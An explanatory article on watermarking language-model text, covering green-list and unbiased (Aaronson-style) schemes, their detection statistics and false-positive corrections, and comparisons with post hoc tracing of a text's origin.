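# Text watermarks that alter next-token probabilities, compared with tracing a text's origin after the fact

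## What does it mean to trace a text to a language model?

Tracing a text to a language model means working out from the text itself whether a model wrote it and, if so, which one. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and readers often cannot tell their prose from a person's. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that most of the harmful uses he could think of depend on hiding the model's part in the writing, as when a student hands in a generated essay or a propagandist floods blogs with comments that falsely appear to come from many people. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) adds that developers need to keep inferior machine-written text out of the training data for later models.

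A developer can prepare for tracing by planting a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that the system creates with a secret key as the model writes. Without a watermark, an investigator has to search the finished text for traces that the model left anyway, which is called post hoc tracing. Both approaches start from the way a model picks its next word.

### How a model writes

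A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them, typically 50,000 or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token on the list. A logit can be any real number, so a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(l_k)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i)}$$

Here $l_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add to one. The resulting probabilities are the next-token distribution. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against any other token by about 2.7, whatever the logits were before.

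The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through the fragment "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary reduced to four words. The table gives the book's logits and probabilities, with the entropy added in the last row.

| Next token | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
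| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Entropy (bits) | | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The system then has to pick a token. Always picking the most likely one ("all") produces generic, repetitive text, so most systems sample instead, which means they draw a token at random according to the probabilities. Here, they would draw "all" about 44 times in 100. Because of this randomness, the same prompt usually gives a different answer each time. The system adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes a new distribution, and the cycle repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The system divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token and a high one makes the probabilities more even.

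Entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is. In bits, it is usually written $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, so four equally likely tokens give 2 bits and a certain token gives zero. Entropy varies widely within real text. After "The weather today was cold and", a model could as well write "overcast" as "grey", an example from Anthropic's explanation for Claude's users, *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). After "Barack", almost the only candidate is "Obama".

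Low-entropy text, in which each next token is highly predictable, is harder to trace by any method. Kirchenbauer and colleagues observe that people and machines complete "The quick brown fox" in the same way, as they do the opening of a routine programming loop. If the two strings are identical, no test that sees only the string can tell whether a person or a machine wrote it. Such text is also hard to watermark, because choosing different tokens to embed a pattern would make it odd or wrong.

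### What the model computes on the way

A language model turns text into logits through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in the text and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are the model's hidden states, also called activations or internal states. In the last step, as the same textbook's chapter *Transformers* explains, the model multiplies the top layer's vector for the most recent token by a matrix to get the logits. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, so its hidden states contain about two million numbers per token.

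A model can produce hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token, even for text it did not write. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can feed in a newspaper article, a student's essay or another model's output and record these vectors. *RepreGuard* (2025) describes a detector that does this by passing every text through a surrogate, a stand-in for whatever model may have written it. Even when the investigator has the right model, the states recovered from a finished text may not match those the model produced while writing it, because each token's vector depends on everything before it and the original prompt is usually missing.

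### Three questions about origin

People who ask where a text came from may want to know whether a machine wrote it, which model wrote it, or whether anyone has changed it since. A tool that works well for one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

A teacher mostly cares whether a machine wrote an essay, and hardly at all which one. Commercial detectors such as Pangram address that question by looking for phrasing that many models share, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". A developer's watermark gives narrower information. Anthropic's key can only be used to estimate how likely it is that Claude had a part in the text. A positive result also answers the teacher's question, at least partly. After a negative result, the text could still come from a human or from another company's model, since that company would use a different key or method. Even with every developer's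 key, the teacher couldn't rule out machines by watermark alone, because some models don't watermark their text.

*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, combines the questions of whether a machine wrote a text and which model wrote it into a single classification task. The task is to pick the text's source from a list containing "human" and several named models. This is convenient for experiments, but it assumes that the true author is on the list, which nobody can guarantee outside an experiment.

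Tracing a text to a model is separate from detecting whether someone has altered it. A digital signature is the right tool for detecting alterations, because changing one character makes the check fail. Watermarks are designed to survive edits, so they are poor at detecting them. Aaronson counted it as a strength of his scheme that the signal survives when someone inserts or deletes a few words. He thought one could, in principle, isolate the parts of a long text that probably came from the model. However, Anthropic's test can't distinguish a passage that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited.

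Tracing an answer back to the training documents that shaped it is a different problem again, with methods of its own.

### Planted marks and post hoc tracing

Pang and colleagues describe the difference between the two approaches using probabilities. In post hoc tracing, the investigator takes a text $y$ and a set of candidate models $M_i$, and looks for the model most likely to have produced the text, the one with the highest $P(y \mid M_i)$. With planted marks, each model has its own marker $M_i'$, and the investigator looks for the marker most likely to be present, the one with the highest $P(M_i' \mid y)$. Identifying a marker is easier, but someone must have planted it beforehand. Post hoc tracing doesn't need this preparation, so it works on text produced before markers were introduced and on models whose developers refuse to cooperate.

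The approaches differ in when the intervention happens, regardless of which part of the model is involved. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a method that adds a small vector to the hidden states at every step of generation, then looks for its influence in the hidden states of the finished text. This plants a mark in the text, even though it never changes the logits directly. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) also adds a vector to hidden states, but only in the model that processes the finished text, so the text carries no planted mark.

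Detecting a text watermark gives a probabilistic result, as post hoc attribution does, although the survey describes attribution by planted marks as deterministic. The two methods differ more in how their error rates are determined. A watermark's pattern is random by design, so its designers can calculate how often an unmarked text would match it by chance, with some care over repeated phrases. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set a threshold at which that should happen about 3 times in 100,000. The error rate of a post hoc detector generally can't be calculated this way. Its makers have to collect human texts and count the mistakes, and the resulting rate holds only for texts like the ones they collected.

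Abdelnabi and Fritz argued in *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer* (2020) that post hoc detectors might not last. They cited one detector whose accuracy dropped on text from a larger model and another that transferred poorly when the sampling method changed, and they proposed watermarks as the more durable alternative. But Aaronson reports in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026) that he still sends academic colleagues to Pangram, a post hoc detector, as a first line of defence, because until then they had had little access to watermark detectors.

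Instead of relying on statistical tests, a developer could store everything its model writes and search for matches. Aaronson considered this and thought it might even be necessary in serious criminal cases. But searching the database could reveal how other customers had used the model. Some matches would also be no evidence that the text came from the model. For example, a list of the first hundred prime numbers will be in the database no matter who typed the copy being examined.

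### Why the mark has to be in the words

Images can be traced more simply. When Claude produces an image file, Anthropic adds a cryptographically signed note to the file's metadata, following C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. The note records that Claude made or processed the file, and any compatible program can check it. Text, however, is mostly not shared as a file. When someone copies a paragraph from a chat window into an email, only the characters are copied, and plain text has no metadata field to hold a signature.

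A system could also mark a text by scattering hidden characters through it in a pattern. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, includes several that take up no visible width. Some would survive pasting, but a simple script can delete them all without changing any words, and retyping the text or reading it off a screenshot also removes them. To survive a change of format, a mark has to be in the words themselves.

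### How to score a detector

Nearly every method, watermark or post hoc, computes a single score for a text and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts (or human texts, for a detector that does not look for a mark) that the test wrongly flags. The detection rate is the share of marked or machine-written texts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays should expect to wrongly accuse about 100 students.

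Many papers instead report a single figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC can hide what matters most, which is how many machine texts a detector catches at a low false positive rate. Suppose one detector scores 90% of machine texts above every human text and cannot distinguish the other 10% from human texts. Suppose another scores 5% of human texts above every machine text and the other 95% below every machine text. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but the first catches 90% of machine texts with no false positives, while the second catches none until its user accepts a false positive rate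 of 5%.

### Where the idea came from

Text marking is older than language models. In 1994, *Electronic Marking and Identification Techniques to Discourage Document Copying*, by Brassil, Low and colleagues, described how a publisher could trace a leaked document to its recipient by slightly shifting lines, words or parts of letters in each copy. Moving 19 lines up or down gave 524,288 distinct versions of a page. The marks often survived photocopying, but copying and pasting the text removed them because they were in the layout. Later researchers therefore changed the language itself, swapping synonyms or rearranging sentences by fixed rules, which Abdelnabi and Fritz criticise as laborious and easy for an adversary to spot. All these methods altered text that already existed. In the autumn of 2022 Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, devised what he believes was the first watermark for language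 models, which replaces some of the randomness in sampling with numbers computed from a secret key. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, in which a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal. OpenAI's leadership decided against deploying it, mostly because it feared that customers would leave for a competitor without a watermark, and Aaronson never wrote the scheme up as a paper. In January 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a different design, which raises the logits of a pseudorandom "green list" of tokens at each step.

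## How does a green-list watermark mark text, and how is it detected?

The watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 leaves the language model itself untouched. It acts between the logits and softmax. For every token of an answer, the system goes through the same steps:

1. The model computes its logits, as it would without a watermark.
2. The system takes the last *h* tokens and combines them with the secret key in a hash function. This is a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
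3. The output becomes the seed, or starting value, of a random number generator. A generator that starts from the same seed always produces the same sequence.
4. The generator shuffles the vocabulary. The first part of the shuffled list, a share γ of all tokens, is the green list, and the rest is the red list.
5. The system adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
6. The system applies softmax to the altered logits and samples the next token as usual.

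The number *h* is the seed window. In the original experiments it was 1, so the green list for each token depended only on the token just before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and γ = 0.5, one set of 25,000 tokens is green after "and" and a different set after "very". The colours are unrelated to meaning, and "grey" may be green in one place and red a sentence later.

The simplest form of the scheme uses no secret key, so anyone who knows the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the lists. In the private form, the system feeds a secret key and the preceding tokens into a standard cryptographic function such as AES or SHA-3, so nobody without the key can compute which tokens are green at a given point.

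### Forbidding red tokens or making them less likely

Kirchenbauer and colleagues begin with a hard version, in which half the vocabulary is green and the model never picks a red token. A person who doesn't know the lists picks a red token about half the time, so the chance of writing *T* tokens without a red one is $1/2^T$, or about 1 in 65,000 for 16 tokens. This makes the watermark easy to detect, but the rule also forces mistakes. If "Obama" is red after "Barack", the model has to write something else.

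The soft version, which adds δ instead of imposing a ban, mostly avoids this problem. Its effect follows from the softmax formula. Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight by $e^\delta$, and softmax then divides all the weights by their new sum. If the green tokens together had probability *P* before, they afterwards have

$$P' = \frac{e^{\delta} P}{1 + (e^{\delta} - 1)P}$$

With δ = 2, $e^\delta$ is about 7.4. If a green token and a red token are tied at 50% each, the green one rises to about 88%. If the green token has only 1% and the red one has 99%, the green one rises to about 7%, and the system still picks the red one about 93 times in 100. So the watermark changes the choice of token much more often when the two are close in probability than when one is nearly certain. The hard version is the limit as δ goes to infinity.

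The same thing happens across a whole distribution. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of four words is continuing the fragment "So long and thanks for", and the key makes "the" and "that" green.

| Next token | List | Probability without watermark | Probability with δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | red | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| the | green | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| your | red | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| that | green | 0.08 | 0.17 |

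The boost raises the green words' share of the probability from 41% to 84%. "The" remains about four times as likely as "that" because both got the same boost. A reader who sees "So long and thanks for the" has no reason to suspect a watermark. A different key might have favoured "all" instead.

### Counting green tokens

To test a text, the detector splits it into tokens. For each token it checks, it rebuilds the green list from the key and the preceding *h* tokens, then tests whether that token is on the list. Let *G* be the number of green tokens among the *T* tokens checked.

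The test starts from the assumption that whoever wrote the text had no knowledge of the lists. In that case each token is green with probability γ, like the toss of a weighted coin. One toss has mean γ and variance γ(1 − γ). If the tosses are independent, both quantities add up over the text, so *G* has mean γT and variance Tγ(1 − γ). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the z-score:

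$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, 140 of them green, and γ = 0.5. Unmarked text of this length would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. The z-score is therefore 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7. The green count roughly follows a normal curve at this length, so the chance of unmarked text scoring at least this high (the p-value) is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 130 million.

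Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4. Under the normal approximation, unwatermarked text exceeds this threshold by chance about 3 times in 100,000. With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text needs at least 129 green tokens to be flagged. Shorter texts need a higher share of green tokens. In a 50-token text, a 70% share gives a z-score of only 2.8.

The calculation doesn't use the model's probabilities, and the detector gets each seed from tokens in the text, so it doesn't need to run the model or know the prompt. The prompt affects only the lists for the first *h* tokens, whose windows include prompt tokens, and the detector can skip those. It can also test an excerpt without the rest of the text. The check therefore takes little compute, and a social media platform could run it without access to the model. If the key is to stay secret, however, the developer has to run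 the detector itself and answer queries. It then also has to watch for users who keep submitting variants of a text until one is no longer flagged.

The detector needs the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, compared six tokenizers and found that they differ even on the word "watermark". It is a single token for the Qwen2.5 models, "water" and "mark" for GPT-Neo, and "waterm" and "ark" for Pythia. Even when two tokenizers cut a word in the same place, they number the pieces differently, and the hash function uses those numbers. When Wang and Li swapped the tokenizer in existing detectors, most of the signal disappeared. This is a problem for a teacher or an editor who doesn't know which model to suspect. Wang and Li's method instead computes keyed scores from the bytes that store the characters, and raises the logits of the tokens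 whose bytes score highest. One detector can then check text from many models if their developers agree to share a key.

### The first experiments

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their scheme on OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta that was small by 2023 standards. They took news-like pages from C4, a large collection of web text, cut off the end of each page, and had the model write a new ending. For each setting they collected about 500 continuations of around 200 tokens. They used the original human-written endings as unmarked text for comparison. The table gives the detection rates for ordinary sampling.

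| Bias δ | Green fraction γ | Detected at z > 4 | Detected at z > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 99.8% |

With δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the continuations contained 159.5 green tokens on average, which gives a z-score of about 8.4, well above the detection threshold. Most of the texts the detector missed had low entropy. In one, the model reproduced a sports interview from its training data almost word for word. It gave each next word such a high probability that the watermark had no visible effect, and the z-score was −1.13. The detector missed none of the roughly 375 continuations with the highest entropy.

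The detection rate also depended on how the system picked tokens. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and finally selects the one with the best overall score, which favours continuations with many green tokens because their logits are higher. With eight beams, δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the detection rate at z > 4 rose from 77% to 87%.

No human text passed the threshold in these runs. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because 500 texts are far too few to check a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. Finding no errors in 500 trials shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.6%, a limit 200 times higher than the rate being checked. The rate of 3 in 100,000 was calculated from the formula, so it depends on the formula's assumptions.

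### Why the real error rate was higher

In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) checked those assumptions on a much larger scale. They took 100,000 Wikipedia passages in several languages, each 256 tokens long, and tested every passage with ten different keys, for a total of a million tests of unmarked text per setting. The detector raised false alarms much more often than the z-test predicted.

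Part of the excess came from using the normal curve. When γ is below one half, the distribution of green counts has a longer tail on the high side, which the symmetrical normal curve underestimates. In an introductory example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with γ = 0.25, a marked text of 36 tokens contained 28 green tokens, when 9 would be expected by chance. They give the probability of this as 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the exact figure is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, nearly 800 times larger. The text would be judged as marked either way, but such errors near the threshold could push a detector's false positive rate above a required limit of one in a million.

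The remedy is to drop the approximation. If the tosses are independent, *G* follows the binomial distribution exactly, and the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{k=G}^{T} \binom{T}{k} \gamma^k (1-\gamma)^{T-k}$$

For 140 green tokens out of 200 with γ = 0.5, the exact p-value is 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the normal approximation is accurate enough here.

The exact test narrowed the gap in the Wikipedia experiment but did not close it, because the tosses are not independent. The same *h* tokens always produce the same green list. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time the name appears, so an article that repeats the name 20 times gets 20 green tokens from a single toss.

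Suppose a person writes a table of 200 tokens in which a line break follows a vertical bar 60 times, and the detector uses *h* = 1 and γ = 0.5. For half of all possible keys, the line break is green after the bar. The other 140 tokens contribute 70 green ones on average, which makes 130 in total and a z-score of 4.2. The count varies by key, and about 60% of the keys in this half give at least the 129 green tokens needed to pass the threshold of 4. The detector would therefore wrongly flag this table with about 30% of all possible keys, although the formula gives an error rate of 3 in 100,000.

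Repetitive text can produce a false positive. Fernandez and colleagues show an unmarked Wikipedia entry about a genus of thrips, a kind of small insect, that contains a long run of the same few tokens. With γ = 0.25 and *h* = 2, the entry's p-value was 10⁻²¹.

To correct for repetition, the detector counts each distinct group of *h* + 1 tokens (the window and the token after it) only once, so repeats add nothing to *G* or *T*. In the table's example, this leaves 141 tokens, of which about 71 are green, and the z-score falls to about 0.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already recommended this correction in their first paper, noting that it can also make the detector more sensitive. Repeated phrases are usually predictable and so carry little of the mark.

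When Fernandez and colleagues combined the exact test with this correction, the measured false positive rates matched the predicted ones for every seed window they tried except *h* = 0, where the measured rates remained slightly too high. They also tried ignoring every token whose preceding window had already appeared, whatever the token was. This discards more evidence, so it detects fewer marked texts.

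In a second study from the Maryland group, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) measured the threshold needed for a false positive rate of 0.1%, which should be 3.09 on the normal curve. When they counted repeats, the threshold stayed above 3.09 even for long texts. When they ignored repeats, it settled at about 3.09 as the texts got longer, although very short texts still needed a threshold closer to 4. ByteMark also counts each combination of context and byte only once.

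### One list for every position

Repetition matters most when the window contains no tokens (*h* = 0). Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) use this design, which they call Unigram, in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. The key splits the vocabulary once, so the same tokens are green at every position in every text. The system still adds δ to the green logits, and the detector still computes the same z-score. Zhao and colleagues chose this design because they consider resistance to edits the most important property of a watermark, and because its simplicity allows proofs.

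They proved results about quality, false positives, detection and edits.

**Quality.** At any single step, the marked and unmarked next-token distributions differ by at most δ²/8 in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With δ = 2, the limit is 0.5. The proof treats the green list as fixed for that step, so the limit also applies to schemes with longer windows. The limit is looser for a whole text because the differences add up from token to token, reaching as much as 100 over 200 tokens when δ = 2. Detection relies on this accumulation, which is why a mark that hardly shows in one word can be obvious in a page.

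For any fixed text with varied wording, a randomly drawn key is very likely to give a low z-score, so a false positive is unlikely. The upper bound on the z-score becomes looser as the same tokens recur more often. The detector can count these repeats, so it could set a separate threshold for each text to keep the false positive rate constant.

The detection z-score of marked text grows with the square root of the text's length, under two assumptions about the model. Its text must be varied enough on average, and making green tokens more likely now must not make them less likely later. A model that never used a word twice would violate the second assumption, because each green word it used early would leave one fewer for the rest of the text.

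Inserting, deleting or replacing tokens can lower the z-score at most in proportion to the number of edits, and Unigram tolerates twice as many edits as a scheme with *h* = 1. A worst case from Kirchenbauer and colleagues shows why. Suppose an attacker who knows the lists replaces 200 tokens in a text of 1,000 green tokens. With *h* = 1, each replacement can turn two tokens red, the new one and the one after it, whose list has changed. This leaves 600 green tokens and a z-score of 6.3. With Unigram's fixed list, each replacement affects only the new token, so 800 green tokens remain and the z-score is 19. To bring the score down to zero, the attacker would have to replace a quarter of the text with *h* = 1 and half of it with Unigram.

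A fixed list is easier for an attacker to learn than one that changes. Words that a marked model uses more often than people do are probably green, and every text the model writes adds to the evidence. Zhao and colleagues simulated an attacker who collected 0.7 million tokens from a marked LLaMA-13B model, compared the word frequencies with those in human text, and replaced the presumed green words with red synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 to between 0.93 and 0.94 when the attacker had a large sample of human text for comparison, and to 0.84 when the attacker knew the whole list. The replacements also made the text much worse, raising its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, from 45 to about 190.

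The experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the conclusion that evasion by looking up synonyms is difficult, but not their broader conclusion that evasion is difficult in practice. WordNet ignores context, and a language model told to avoid certain words would do far better. Zhao and colleagues also propose replacing the list from time to time, which would limit what an attacker can learn but require the detector to try every list that had been used.

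Correcting for repeats also weakens detection more when the list is fixed. With *h* = 0, the detector has to ignore every repeated word, such as each "the" after the first. When Zhao and colleagues did this on LLaMA-13B text that ChatGPT had paraphrased, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 78% to 68% on one set of prompts and from 85% to 77% on another. In their main experiments they counted repeats and suggested a threshold of 6 instead of 4.

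### How many tokens should the seed depend on?

A longer window makes the lists harder to learn. With *h* = 1, someone who collects enough marked text can tabulate what follows each token. A word that follows "and" less often than expected, for example, is probably on the red list for "and". Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to submit $|V|^{1+h}$ tokens to the detector to learn every list, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this is 2.5 billion with *h* = 1 and 125 trillion with *h* = 2. A partial attack takes much less work because the lists after common words are the most useful and the quickest to learn.

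However, a longer window makes the watermark more fragile. The detector can recover a token's colour only if the token and the *h* tokens before it are unchanged. If someone replaces 30% of the tokens at random, the share of positions that survive is $0.7^{h+1}$, which is 70% with *h* = 0, 49% with *h* = 1 and 17% with *h* = 4. The colours at the other positions are random again.

Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect with Guanaco-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA. They generated 10,000 answers for each setting with γ = 0.25, used the corrected test, and allowed 1 false positive in 100,000.

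| Seed window | δ = 3, unedited | δ = 3, 30% replaced | δ = 4, unedited | δ = 4, 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 58% | 20% | 70% | 39% |
| h = 1 | 77% | 30% | 88% | 58% |
| h = 4 | 76% | 3% | 88% | 14% |

The calculation predicts the drop from *h* = 1 to *h* = 4. The weak result for *h* = 0 is more surprising, since a fixed list should be the hardest to disturb. One reason is that, after discarding repeats, the detector had about 100 tokens per answer to count with *h* = 0, compared with 150 for the longer windows. Strong marks with short windows also tended to make the model repeat itself.

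Zhao and colleagues reached the opposite ranking. After ChatGPT rewrote the marked text, Unigram's detection rate on one set of prompts was 87%, compared with 57% for a window of one token. But they allowed 1 false positive in 100 and counted every repeated word. They also tested a different kind of editing, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Together, the results suggest that the advantage of a fixed list shrinks, and may vanish, when the detector must have a very low false positive rate.

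Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended a window of two or three tokens for the basic scheme. *WeaveMark* (2026), which describes a watermark that carries a longer message, compares windows of two, three and four tokens. Scattered substitutions, insertions and deletions did sharply more damage as the window grew, while summarising the text made little difference until the window reached four. In *AutoMark* (2026), shorter windows also help the watermark survive edits, but the same windows recur more often, which makes the model's texts resemble one another. Its system records the seeds used within an answer and leaves the next token unmarked when a seed repeats.

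A better hash function can reduce the conflict. The basic scheme mixes all *h* tokens into one seed, so changing any of them gives a new list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a rule that hashes each of the *h* tokens separately and uses only the smallest result. If someone changes one token in a window of four, the chance that it had the smallest result is only 1 in 4. The rule also includes the candidate token in the hash, so a word's colour depends partly on the word itself. This makes the lists harder to reconstruct from word counts, but the system has to work out each candidate's colour separately. In practice it checks only the 40 candidates with the highest logits, because δ is unlikely to raise any others enough for them to be chosen.

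In the reliability study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared such a rule with *h* = 4 to the basic scheme with *h* = 1. Both produced equally varied text, and the *h* = 4 watermark survived paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 better. The improvement came from the hash function, since the basic way of mixing four tokens did badly in the same test.

A developer can also protect the lists without a longer window by using several keys and choosing one at random for each answer. If every token is green under exactly half of the keys, someone who averages over many answers sees no bias. The detector then has to try every key, which raises the chance of a false positive. With ten keys, a threshold of 4 would give about 3 false positives in 10,000 instead of 3 in 100,000, and the developer would have to raise the threshold to about 4.5 to restore the original rate.

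## Can a watermark leave the model's word choices unchanged on average?

Switching between several keys hides which words a green-list watermark favours, but it doesn't restore the model's original probabilities. Suppose a model continuing "The weather today was cold and" gives "grey" 70% and "overcast" 30%. The bias δ is 2, and each key puts exactly one of the two words on the green list. Half of the keys raise the probability of "grey" to 95%, and the other half lower it to 24%. The average is 59%, so across many keys the system writes "overcast" more often than the unwatermarked model would.

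In a distortion-free watermark, these shifts cancel out exactly. If $p(x)$ is the model's probability for token $x$ and $p_k(x)$ is its probability under key $k$, then averaging over randomly drawn keys gives

$$\mathbb{E}_k[p_k(x)] = p(x)$$

for every token. Any single key still tilts the choice, and the detector, which has the key, can look for that tilt. A reader without the key can't know which way it tilted a particular choice, so the choice looks like an ordinary random draw. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, use the term "distortion-free", while other papers say "unbiased" or "non-distortionary".

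### One token, one text or many texts

*Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a service that supplies random bits. The service's secret key is a single random bit, which it returns for every request. Someone who makes one request is equally likely to see 0 or 1, while the owner of the key knows the result in advance. Repeated requests reveal the scheme because they all return the same bit.

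"Unchanged on average" can mean several things. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the *Nature* paper on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier authors had used the same label for guarantees of different strength. The weakest guarantee is that, averaged over random seeds, each possible next token has the probability the model gave it. A stronger one is that every complete answer is as likely as it would be without the watermark. The strongest extends this to a set of texts taken together.

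The difference matters, for example, when a model writes out a series of coin tosses. If one seed determines every toss, each toss on its own still comes up heads for half of all keys, so the single-token guarantee holds, but the text consists entirely of heads or entirely of tails. Giving each toss an independent seed makes the text look like a fair series. If the system reuses those seeds for the next request, however, it writes the same series again, which only a guarantee over several texts rules out.

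Hu and colleagues prove that if the guarantee over one text holds, any measure of a single answer's quality, such as a translation score or a reader's rating, has the same expected value with and without the watermark. This remains true even if a user could discover the watermark by sending many requests.

However, the expected value is an average over keys, and a developer may keep one key for a long time. In practice the guarantee relies on the hash function, which turns different preceding words into unrelated seeds, so one key used in thousands of different contexts behaves much like thousands of different keys. This argument fails when the same context keeps recurring.

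### Aaronson's rule

The watermark that Aaronson devised at OpenAI in 2022 meets the single-token condition. For each candidate token $i$, the system computes a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 from the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson said that he was using runs of five tokens, which means the candidate and the four tokens before it. If the model gives token $i$ probability $p_i$, the system picks the token with the largest value of

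$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

Here is the rule at work on the two weather words.

| Token | Model's probability *p* | Keyed number *r* | $r^{1/p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

The watermark picks "overcast", although the model gave it less than half the probability of "grey". The exponent $1/p$ lowers a token's score more when the token is less likely. If the random number for both words had been 0.9, "grey" would have scored 0.86 and "overcast" 0.70. When the number for "grey" is 0.5, "overcast" wins only if its own number is above 0.74.

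With these handicaps, each token wins exactly as often as it should. "Grey" wins whenever the number for "overcast" is below $r_{\text{grey}}^{0.3/0.7}$. All values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the chance of this is $r_{\text{grey}}^{3/7}$ itself. Averaging over all possible values of $r_{\text{grey}}$ gives

$$\int_0^1 r^{3/7}\,dr = \frac{1}{1 + 3/7} = 0.7$$

which is the model's probability for "grey". The result holds for any number of tokens. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a race in which token $i$ finishes after a time $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$. These times follow an exponential distribution with rate $p_i$, and the chance that a given token finishes first is its share of the total rate, or $p_i$. This is why the method also goes by the name of exponential minimum sampling. Many papers call it Gumbel sampling, after a related way of drawing random samples.

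Once the key and the preceding text are fixed, the next token is fully determined, so it has a probability of 100% for someone who knows the key. Anyone else would have to break the cryptographic function that produced the numbers used to choose the token in order to tell the choice from an ordinary random draw. Aaronson writes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the scheme leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only how the system uses them.

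To test a text, the detector recomputes $r$ for each token and adds up $\ln(1/(1-r))$. It needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. In unmarked text, $r$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so each token contributes 1 on average. Winning tokens tend to have higher values of $r$ and so contribute more. The "overcast" in the table contributes 2.3, whereas "grey" would have contributed 0.7. When two tokens are equally likely, the winner contributes 1.5 on average. When the model gives one token a probability of 1, that token wins whatever its $r$, so the average stays at 1 and the token provides no evidence of a watermark. Aaronson proved that the amount of text needed grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token, so halving the entropy quadruples it.

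### When the same seed comes back

Under Aaronson's rule with a fixed key, the same prompt always gets the same answer, because it gives the same seed, which gives the same first word, and so on to the end. Aaronson suggested using several watermarks, or mixing in some true randomness, though the randomness would weaken the signal.

Repetition can also damage a single text. Kuditipudi and colleagues asked Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, for various lists while using a version of Aaronson's rule in which the numbers depended only on the preceding token. A list has the same comma or line break before every item. That separator produced the same numbers each time, which favoured the same continuation, so the lists degenerated into repetition. Making the numbers depend on more of the preceding tokens helped a great deal, but even using four didn't always prevent the repetition.

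Aaronson says that his scheme does not reduce quality at all, while Kuditipudi and colleagues say that the scheme is not distortion-free. These claims only appear to contradict each other, because Aaronson's proof assumes fresh random numbers for each word choice and the objection concerns whole texts, in which the same numbers can recur.

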